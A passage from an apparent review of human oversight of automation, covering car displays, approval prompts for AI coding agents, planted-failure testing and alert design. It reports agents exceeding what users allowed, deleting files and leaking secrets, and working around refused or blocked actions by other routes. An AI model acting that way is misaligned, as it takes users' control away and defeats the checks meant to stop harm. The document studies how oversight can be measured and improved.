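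In the first study, 32 people watched 50-second videos of a simulated city ride. The colours appeared on a tablet in the centre of the car, much like the screens in current cars, or as an overlay on the windows. Some versions coloured only moving road users, and others also coloured signposts. In the second study, 41 people watched real footage from Ulm, once plain and once with an overlay from actual recognition software, which flickered where the software was unsure. The table compares the fullest overlay with no display. (Scores are comparable only within a study.)

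| Measure | Simulated ride, 32 people | Real footage, 41 people |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.29 without, 5.17 with (just short of significant) | 3.31 without, 3.32 with |
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | 16.3 without, 19.6 with (significant) | 16.6 without, 21.0 with (significant) |
| Takeovers or missed hazards | No measurement | No measurement |

The overlay made people feel more aware in both studies, but SART ratings cannot show whether they actually were more aware. The first study came closest to an objective check when it asked people how far away the car could detect objects, and their answers did not differ significantly between the displays.

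The participants were also passengers in a car that drove itself, and they could not intervene. One nevertheless reported feeling "more safe and in control" with the display. Another, who saw the flickering overlay, realised how poor the recognition was and said they had trusted the car too much without the overlay. The same kind of display can therefore create an illusion of control in one person and correct it in another. Part of the difference may be whether the display makes its errors visible, since the first study's overlay was perfect and had no errors to show.

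Other experiments suggest that people judge a car partly by its display. In *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?*, a virtual-reality study with 20 participants, Colley, Krauß and colleagues (2021) found that all four displays they tested raised trust and perceived safety, with hardly any difference between them. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) found that people who disliked a display also rated the car's abilities lower. The researchers also saw signs of overtrust in general.

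There is some evidence that coloured scenes help people perceive hazards. *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception* reports two studies, aimed at remote driving, in which partly coloured scenes usually worked as well as a realistic view and sometimes better. The results are encouraging for remote driving, but a driver in the car already has the realistic view. The screen helps her only if it shows her something she would otherwise miss, and she has to look away from the road to read it unless it is a head-up display.

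The display people trust most is not necessarily the safest. In an experiment by Koo and colleagues, summarised by Colley and colleagues, people trusted the car most when it explained only why it was acting. They drove most safely when it also told them how it was acting, although the extra information could overload them.

### Showing the car's uncertainty

A display can show how far the driver should rely on the car, rather than what the car has detected. According to Colley and colleagues, Helldin and colleagues (2013) found that drivers who saw an abstract indication of the car's uncertainty took over control sooner but trusted the automation less. Beller and colleagues showed a simple human-like symbol when the car reached its limits. Drivers who saw it took over with more time left before a collision, were more aware, and trusted the automation more.

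The displays had similar effects on takeovers in both experiments, but drivers' trust was lower in Helldin's and higher in Beller's. The lower trust in Helldin's experiment may have been more accurate, while Beller's drivers may have trusted the car more because the display showed them its limits. A manufacturer that chose between these displays by asking drivers how much they trusted the car could reject one that made takeovers faster.

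An uncertainty display can also distract the driver. Kunze and colleagues argued that reading uncertainty from the instrument panel adds to the driver's workload. In a 2019 study, they conveyed uncertainty through a light strip at the edge of drivers' vision and a vibrating seat, which let drivers pay more attention to the road. This does not by itself show that the drivers took over faster or more safely.

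All of these displays depend on the car detecting its own uncertainty. Claims Journal reports that in March 2026 NHTSA escalated an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas with FSD over concerns that the system may fail to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility. If the car does not detect that glare has blinded a camera, an uncertainty display will show low uncertainty when the driver most needs a warning. Drivers who have learned to rely on the display could then be slower to take over than drivers who never had one.

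In the Mountain View crash, the NTSB found that Autopilot momentarily lost its prediction of the lane lines as it steered into the triangle, but it didn't alert the driver. A warning at that moment would have given him nearly six seconds to react. He was looking at his phone and might have missed a symbol on the instrument panel, but he could have noticed a sound or a vibrating seat.

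## Approval prompts and watch screens for AI agents

The Mountain View driver had about six seconds to notice that his car was steering wrongly. Someone supervising an AI agent often has as long as she wants, because the agent can stop before an action and wait for her answer. She should therefore be able to respond in time, and a refusal normally stops the action. But she still has to notice the dangerous request among the harmless ones and understand what it would do.

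An AI agent combines a language model, which produces text, with tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how these parts work together. The user describes a task, and the model writes a request to use a tool. A program called the harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which writes the next request. This loop may run hundreds of times before the task is finished. On a personal computer, the agent usually has the user's own privileges, so it can delete any file the user can.

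Operators mostly supervise agents through one of two interfaces. With approval prompts, the harness pauses before an action, shows the command and waits for a yes or no. Many prompts also offer a third answer, which is to allow the action and not ask again. A watch screen is usually split in two, with the agent's plan as text on one side and its live actions on the other, and the operator can interrupt at any time. The two interfaces resemble the Patriot's two modes: a prompt requires the operator's approval, whereas on a watch screen the agent carries on unless she objects. (Many watch screens also ask for approval before a sensitive step, such as placing an order.)

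Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review by another AI model, which users could not inspect or control very well.

### What people catch at a prompt

The largest test of approval prompts comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 professional testers whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that reviews actions in place of the user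 and blocks those it judges dangerous.

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. The numbers that Anthropic reports give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, the number caught would have risen from 937 to 943, so people reviewing in this way would have been a poor backup for the classifier.

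The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people give less attention to permission requests as the requests accumulate. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who click fastest may also get through the most prompts, which would lower the later figure even if nobody's attention had declined. Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

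Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making the classifier the default for many users. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer protecting her own project. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this tends to make people more careful. The 13.6% could therefore be too low or too high for ordinary work.

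More seriously, Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate alongside these figures. A classifier that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones but been useless. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* does give error rates, but from other data. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' everyday use, and it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

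The classifier described in the earlier post had a quick, cautious first stage that blocked 8.5% of everyday actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. A second stage re-examined the actions the first had flagged, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user knows immediately whether she meant to allow that. Testers had little chance to use this kind of knowledge on the planted commands, because the project wasn't theirs and the commands were obviously dangerous. The study is therefore good evidence that people overlook dangerous commands, but weaker evidence that a classifier is better at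 judging what a user wants.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This result is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work.

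### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many of them are clicking by reflex. The experiment supports this suggestion much better than the approval rate does. If 5 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.5% of them, which is more than Claude Code's users do. The table compares that reviewer with three others in an invented example:

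| Reviewer | Approval rate | Harmful requests stopped, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects only the harmful requests | 99.5% | 5 |
| Rejects the harmful requests and 25 harmless ones | 97% | 5 |
| Rejects 30 requests at random | 97% | 0.15 on average |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 |

If two reviewers both approve 97% of requests, one can therefore stop all the harmful requests while the other stops almost none. Telling the reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were harmful, as the researchers did with the planted commands.

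Users reject far more of the plans that Claude Code proposes (39%) than of the single actions it asks to take (3%). Anthropic takes this as a sign that users review plans more closely, which may be right, since a plan is in ordinary language and appears before the work begins, when it is easy to change. But users can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another approach, and they have less to disagree with in a single action that is part of a plan they already accepted. The difference shows that users do reject proposals, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step more often in a plan than in a prompt.

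The approval rate also leaves out actions taken without a prompt, so a user who approves 97% of the prompts she sees may have turned off most prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have used a mode that skips permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands (text instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

### Unread and unreadable prompts

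Zhong and colleagues studied what happens when these safeguards fail. They collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness. The harm included wiped drives, leaked passwords and files that agents had overwritten with placeholder text.

Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported cases. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, usually by turning the prompts off. In 31, the prompt did not give enough information for a sensible decision, and some cases involved both problems. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 cases and the harness to 218, so inattentive users were rarely the whole explanation. Because people chose which cases to publish, the reports are useful for identifying ways that oversight fails, but can't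 be used to estimate how often it does.

Even a careful reader can fail to understand what they are approving if the prompt is uninformative. In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word with another in a file. The prompt showed a dense one-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for both words. An operator would have to know the scripting language to see that the script's only effect was to change one word.

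Short commands can be worse, because a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Zhong and colleagues also describe how a command to build a program could run code hidden in a component written by someone else. That code could read the user's private login key, and the prompt would show no sign of it. A classifier that sees only the command and the user's instructions may miss it too.

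Prompts that operators don't read and prompts they can't understand need different remedies. Showing fewer prompts might let operators pay more attention to each one, but they still couldn't tell what a hidden script does. Prompts that describe an action's consequences could help with that, if the system can work them out in advance.

Refusing a request doesn't always prevent the outcome the user objected to either, because an agent can often get the same result in another way. If a filter blocks the usual command for deleting files, the agent can write a short program that deletes them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who refused several of Codex's requests. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Users often do want an agent to find another way, though, such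 as finishing a task without reading a password file.

Users who notice harm only after it happens may be unable to undo it. Where the reports studied by Zhong and colleagues include this information, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, but 40% of cases were unrecoverable.

### How careful do developers think they are?

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

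About three quarters of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% looked more closely at unexpected requests. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access. This is sensible when the main risk is losing files, but read access can also do permanent harm, because a password can't be taken back once an attacker has it. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed.

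The survey also suggests that people overestimate how well they understand agents. While 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, 63% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. People could give both answers if they think they understand how an agent generally works but can't verify a particular action. In the interviews, where people had to explain themselves, almost half described their understanding as partial or absent.

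The 47.7% of survey respondents who say they read carefully cannot be compared directly with the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, because the two groups were different. The survey also relied on volunteers, many of whom may have had strong views about agents. To measure an illusion of control, researchers would have to ask people how many dangerous requests they would catch and then test the same people.

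Developers who review an agent's code carefully may not review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. An action can leak a password or delete a file without leaving any trace in the code, so a developer who has checked every line may feel she has supervised the agent thoroughly even though she has not checked its actions.

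Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who weren't. Awareness probably didn't cause this, since people who use agents heavily are likely to hear about more incidents and also to face more prompts.

People outside software development also approve harmful requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that non-developers who set their own permission rules had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

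### Watching an agent use the web

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a watch screen in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. Dark patterns are designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing or a page that makes an optional account look compulsory. The researchers built 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern. The 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's web agent, Operator, on the other eight. They did not know that the study was about manipulation.

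Participants supervised recordings of the agent, not a live agent. They could pause the video, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping the rest of the task. They could not take over and finish the task in their own way.

According to Tang and colleagues, supervision made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks. But in the rates they report, avoidance rose in only ten tasks, stayed at 100% in four and fell in two. The average rose from 72% when people worked alone to 85% when they supervised Operator. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice could shift a rate by nine percentage points. One of the two declines, from 100% to 91%, may reflect just one person.

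The study compared supervised agents with people working alone, not with the agent alone, so the improvement doesn't measure what the supervisors added. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 patterns without supervision and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The average avoidance rates for these two groups of tasks are very different:

| What Operator did without supervision | People working alone | People supervising Operator |
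|---|---|---|
| Avoided the pattern (11 tasks) | 90% | 98% |
| Stopped to ask the user (5 tasks) | 33% | 54% |

The agent may therefore be responsible for much of the success on the first 11 tasks. In the other five, where the agent handed the decision back to the person, supervisors still fell for the manipulation almost half the time. They did better than people working alone in four of those five tasks, so being asked may have helped, but it was far from reliable.

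Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to participants' caution. Participants often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This let them avoid a manipulation without recognising it, but it also left the task unfinished, a drawback that the avoidance rate doesn't measure.

Watching also narrowed what people looked at, an effect Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. Several participants said they paid attention only to the product the agent had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." The agent's choices acted much like the cues in Yeh's experiments. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves. But the difference is small, and some manipulations may have been harder to see because the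 agent never went near them.

The split screen took effort to follow. Eight participants described switching between the plan and the live actions, and sometimes missing a step because the display had already changed. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. While working out whether it had picked a product for its price, they had less attention for the page.

Participants also described a weaker sense of control. They were happy to let the agent fill in forms, but wanted to make purchases and choose between products themselves. They were frustrated when the agent chose without asking. This finding comes from interviews rather than a rating scale, so the size of the effect is unknown. The recordings may have contributed to the weaker sense of control, since participants could stop the agent but not redirect it.

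People avoided more of the manipulative designs even though they felt less in control. Their sense of control may have fallen because the agent was visibly making choices that they considered their own, as in Berberian's flight simulation. They may still have been better protected because the agent ignored many of the manipulations and they stopped it when something looked odd, neither of which required them to feel in charge.

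Participants' weaker feeling of control was partly accurate, because they had less say over which product the agent bought, even if they were better protected from a hidden subscription.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem goes beyond tiring prompts and awkward screens. They start from the premise that good oversight requires attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work, and argue that prolonged use of AI weakens all three, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". This extends Bainbridge's argument about process plants to agents. Theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's research and reports no new data.

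The premise about attention has the best support. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study fits it, as do the practitioners who said they had become less careful. But a person who stops reading prompts after an hour may still be able to judge them, and may do better the next morning. Such a lapse of attention calls for breaks or fewer prompts rather than the practice that a lasting loss of skill would require.

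The evidence for a lasting loss is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people who used AI did less critical thinking, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Most of these studies are about using AI to do a task, not supervising an agent. If skill fades because people no longer do the work, delegation is the cause, and closely reviewing the agent's work might even slow the loss. Some skills may also fade more than others, as they did among the airline pilots in Casner's research.

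Experienced users' behavior is also hard to square with a simple decline. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned to step in when the work goes wrong instead of judging every action. Developers in Wu and colleagues' own survey said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. This doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous command, which may finish before they can interrupt it. The records also don't show whether people changed as they gained experience or whether those who kept using the tool were different from the start.

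Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. The first point gives good reason to expect oversight to be hard, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it. To show that, researchers would have to follow people for months, test them with planted errors, and compare those who supervise agents with similar people who do the same work by hand.

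They agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but say these would not solve the problem because an explanation helps only someone who is still paying attention and can tell when it is wrong. The practitioners' answers support the point about attention, since 42% said they sometimes reduced or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

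Finally, Mitchell and colleagues argue that if developers treat a user's approval as a sign that an action was good, tired users will teach the system that careless actions are acceptable. The system might then learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would make users even less careful. They present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it in any real system. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, which shows how misleading approvals could be as training data.

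## Designs and tests that strengthen oversight

A planted event is a known failure or hazard that researchers insert into an operator's work to test whether she catches it. Anthropic's researchers planted dangerous commands, so they could count how many their testers missed, a count that nobody has in everyday supervision.

An operator's confidence can't replace a test of how well she catches failures, because her confidence reflects only the failures she noticed and how well things turned out. Without such a test, designers can't tell whether a change makes her better at catching failures or only makes her feel better informed.

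### Planting a failure

Suppose an operator watches railway cameras while software draws boxes around possible hazards. During an ordinary shift, testers could insert a recorded image of a fallen tree into one camera's picture, with no box around it. They would record when she reports the object, what she says it is, and when she presses the stop button. They would intercept the stop command before it reaches a real train and calculate whether it would have stopped the train in time.

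These records cover all four conditions of actual control, so a failed test also shows what to repair. If she never saw the tree, a different display might help. If she saw it but pressed the button too late, she needs earlier warnings or a faster way to stop the train.

Testers also have to count false stops. They have to plant hazards that the software misses, or they will learn only whether the operator responds to the boxes the software draws.

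### False threats in real bags

Airport security officers, known as screeners, look for guns, knives and bombs in X-ray images of passengers' bags. Real threats are so rare that screeners get almost no feedback on how well they search. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a remedy that airports already use every day. A threat-image-projection system takes an X-ray image of a threat item from a library and merges it into the image of a real bag on the belt. If the screener reports the item, the system immediately identifies it as fictitious.

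The system also records the share of these images that she detects, called her hit rate. Under EU rules, a screener at many airports who falls below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass an image test before she resumes screening. Screeners at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied caught 88% of the projected threats on average. Earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%.

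A hit rate measures only how often a screener recognises a gun in an image. An airport needs drills with real objects to test whether she would also keep hold of the right bag and call the right person.

### Why people miss rare targets

The prevalence of a target is the share of cases in which it appears. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people miss a larger share of targets when prevalence is low. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misses in the 2005 laboratory task rose from 7% to 30% when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%.

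Professionals show the effect too. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) gave screeners five sets of bag images. Threats were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners did better in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

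According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested radiologists in their normal work by slipping 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening workload over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 scans in a single session, in which half the scans showed cancer. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of banned item.

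| Task | Missed when more common | Missed when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory search | 7% (present in half the trials) | 30% (present in 1%) |
| Breast scans | 12% (half the scans) | 30% (normal clinic work) |
| Baggage game | 8% (items appearing over 1% of the time) | 73% (items appearing under 0.15%) |

Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* stresses that the researchers chose the breast-scan cases for the study, not to measure overall performance, so the figures do not show how many cancers that hospital usually misses. The two readings also differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists knew the later one was part of a study. In the game, players who were good at finding common banned items still missed most of the very rare ones, which shows that prevalence matters for each kind of target separately.

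According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people miss rare targets partly because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one and look at fewer objects before giving up. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that someone who nearly always answers "nothing there" may also give that answer too quickly out of habit. A button for taking back the last answer might let people correct some of these misses, but it won't help with an object they never looked at.

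The effect is a problem for anyone who supervises automation, because making a system more reliable makes its failures rarer. In the laboratory figures, people miss 7% of targets when half of the cases contain one, and 30% when only 1% do. Over 1,000 cases, that is 35 missed targets at the higher rate and three at the lower. So a more reliable system can leave fewer failures uncaught even though its operator catches a smaller share of them. A test done when the system was less reliable will overstate the share the operator catches now.

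### Do planted events improve detection?

If rarity causes the misses, planting more targets might reduce them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

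*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared such bursts with planted targets spread through the task, which is closer to what airports do. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among 12 shapes, most of them Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the 250 real trials. Some students also had a burst of 50 extra trials with feedback, half of which contained a T. Others had 50 extra trials scattered among the real ones, each with a T and feedback.

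Both methods helped students find more of the targets in the real trials, and the benefit did not differ significantly between them. False alarms stayed below about 2%. Students also took longer to decide that there was no target (about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8), as we would expect if they were searching more thoroughly.

Later experiments gave a less hopeful explanation. When students had to look for both a T and an O, planting mostly Ts helped them mainly with Ts. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew people's eyes towards objects that shared features with the targets researchers had planted most, but did not make people inspect more items. The benefit also seemed to come from the impression that targets were common rather than from the feedback itself.

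Planting only one kind of failure may train operators to find only that kind. If every planted command for an AI agent deletes files, reviewers may get better at spotting deletions but not leaked passwords. Testers can vary the failures they plant, but they can't include failures nobody has thought of.

The benefits of planted events also have to be weighed against other uses of the same time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them into a simulated screening task led to no more cancer detections than having two people screen the images. The strongest reason to plant events is to measure performance, and any improvement in detection is a secondary benefit.

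### How many planted events are enough?

Suppose an operator catches all 30 events that testers plant. It would be wrong to conclude that she misses nothing. If her true miss rate is m, and each event is an independent test, the chance that she catches n events in a row is:

(1 − m)ⁿ

If her true miss rate were 9.5%, she would still have a 5% chance of catching all 30 events (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). Her perfect score therefore rules out only miss rates above about 10%, at 95% confidence. If she misses one of the 30, that limit rises to about 15%.

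| Planted events, all caught | Highest miss rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

An operator who meets one planted event a week would need almost six years to complete 299 of them. Pooling results from 20 operators, with 15 events each, would be faster, but it would measure the group's average and reveal very little about any one person. Anthropic's study was an extreme case of pooling, with more than 1,000 testers and one event each, so it gives a precise average but cannot show whether any individual reviewer is reliable.

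Planting failures more often produces results sooner, but it also changes what the test measures. If real failures occur once in 10,000 cases and testers plant one in every 50, the operator is searching for something fairly common. Her score is a fair guide to her performance as long as testers keep planting failures at that rate. If the organisation tests her for a month and then stops, the score probably overstates her performance afterwards.

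### Can operators learn to spot the tests?

A planted event is a poor test if the operator can tell it is planted. She may look for signs of the test instead of signs of danger, and her score will then be weak evidence of how well she would detect real failures. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite an ethnographic study in which screeners recognised some projected threats because they looked artificial.

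To find out how common this was, they asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected-threat images from their own airport. After correcting for how they had sampled the images, they found that 24% had a visible flaw. Either the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or it lay at an angle that made no sense among neatly packed items. Unrealistic scenarios were also common, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. In all, 34% of the images had a visible flaw, an unrealistic scenario or both.

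The participants had just spent an hour learning about such flaws and knew that every image contained a projected threat, so the result does not show that screeners recognise a third of the tests at work. When the researchers asked only whether an image looked artificial in general, the figure was 14%.

In the worst case, screeners would have caught all of the unrealistic 34%. To reach an overall hit rate of 88%, they would then have caught about 82% of the others ((0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66 ≈ 0.82). Their miss rate on realistic threats would be about 18% instead of 12%. That error would be serious for an airport that sets its minimum hit rate near 88%, but the test would still be informative.

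Of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray, 65% had a flaw or an unrealistic scenario, compared with 8% of those projected into a bag or suitcase. Software could partly fix this problem by projecting threats into bags more often, although screeners would then get less practice with trays.

Projected images test how well screeners read X-rays but not the rest of a checkpoint's work, and this omission matters more than their lack of realism. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates for baggage screeners as high as 95%, a figure from undercover tests at American airports that the press reported in 2015. Investigators in those tests carried mock explosives and banned weapons through checkpoints, so they were testing body searches, procedures and teamwork as well as the reading of X-ray images. A checkpoint can have screeners who are good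 at reading images and still let a weapon through.

### Vibration cues

Tests like these let us judge a design by the failures it helps people catch. Some designs aim to improve noticing, the first condition. Boeing 747 pilots in the eye-tracking study often missed automatic mode changes, which appeared only as small labels on a busy display.

In *Good Vibrations* (1999), Sklar and Sarter alerted pilots in a simulator to unexpected mode changes using a visual signal, a vibration on the wrist or both. The pilots detected more of the changes and responded faster when the alert included vibration than when it was only visual. The vibration did not disturb the visual tasks they were doing at the same time, and it worked as well when those tasks kept their eyes busy.

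This is direct evidence about whether pilots notice mode changes, because the researchers triggered the changes and could count how many the pilots missed. It is weaker evidence about whether pilots understand what a change means. The Asiana crew, for example, might have felt a vibration when the autothrottle went into HOLD and still believed that it would add power when the speed fell.

The signal also has to stay rare enough to be informative. Airliners change modes many times on a normal flight, mostly as the pilots expect, so pilots would soon learn to ignore a wristband that buzzed at every change. Limiting the buzz to unexpected changes would require some way to determine what the pilots expected.

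### Terrain warnings

Terrain warnings are the clearest case in which directing a pilot's attention saves lives. For decades, one of the main causes of airline deaths was controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into the ground. After an airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board, American regulators ordered airlines to fit large aircraft with a ground-proximity warning system.

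The early system measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below and sounded an alarm when that height was shrinking too fast. It could not detect a steep mountain ahead, so the warning sometimes came too late. Newer systems, which airlines began to install in the late 1990s, compare the aircraft's position and projected flight path with a terrain database. They can warn a crew up to about a minute before impact.

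Crashes of this kind became much rarer in fleets with these warnings, even as traffic grew. Navigation, radar coverage and crew training improved in the same period, so we can't tell from the accident record exactly how many lives the warnings saved. But these crashes happen because crews don't realize they are approaching the ground, and the warnings alert them to it, so they probably contributed substantially to the decline.

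Two accidents show the warning's limits. In 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, and the crew did not know there were mountains ahead. The early type of system sounded about 12 seconds before impact. The pilots pulled up at once but left the speed brakes extended. Retracting them promptly might have let the aircraft clear the ridge. In 2010, an Airblue Airbus flew into hills near Islamabad because the captain did not respond properly to repeated warnings from the newer type of system.

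Terrain warnings work well, even though the cues in Yeh's experiments made people more likely to miss a more important target nearby. One reason is that a terrain warning points to the most urgent danger, so there is seldom anything more important for the crew to miss. Another is that the crew responds the same way every time. They pull up first and work out the cause later, so they need to understand very little before they act. An alert about an AI agent's action seldom has either advantage, because the reviewer has to work out whether the action is dangerous before she knows what to do.

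### Displays that explain the automation

When the right response depends on the situation, the operator needs to understand what the automation is doing. Designers can add the automation's current state, reasons and predictions to the display, an approach researchers call transparency. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) covers 17 controlled experiments in which people responded to an agent's proposals, supervised agents or only monitored them.

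The overall trend favoured transparency, most clearly where people responded to proposals or supervised agents. In those settings, situation awareness and performance improved without adding to workload. The results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the designers had built the explanation into the existing display. Explanations in a separate window draw attention away from what they explain.

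Seventeen experiments with different tasks and measures are better evidence for a trend than for a precise figure, and good average performance doesn't show how people handle the cases that matter most for oversight. An explanation can help an operator spot a bad proposal by revealing a wrong assumption, but it can also lead her to accept one if the reasoning sounds good. To separate these effects, experimenters have to plant wrong proposals with plausible explanations.

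*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a new display of an AI agent's past steps helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence. A display can therefore speed up error detection without making people's confidence better calibrated.

### Rules that users write in advance

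Another approach is to let users make decisions before the agent starts, when they are not under time pressure. For example, a user could decide that the agent may never delete anything, and the system would enforce that rule whether or not she is paying attention later. However, she must understand in advance which actions the rule will cover.

In August 2026, Yan tested the idea with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never"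 for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | AI reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

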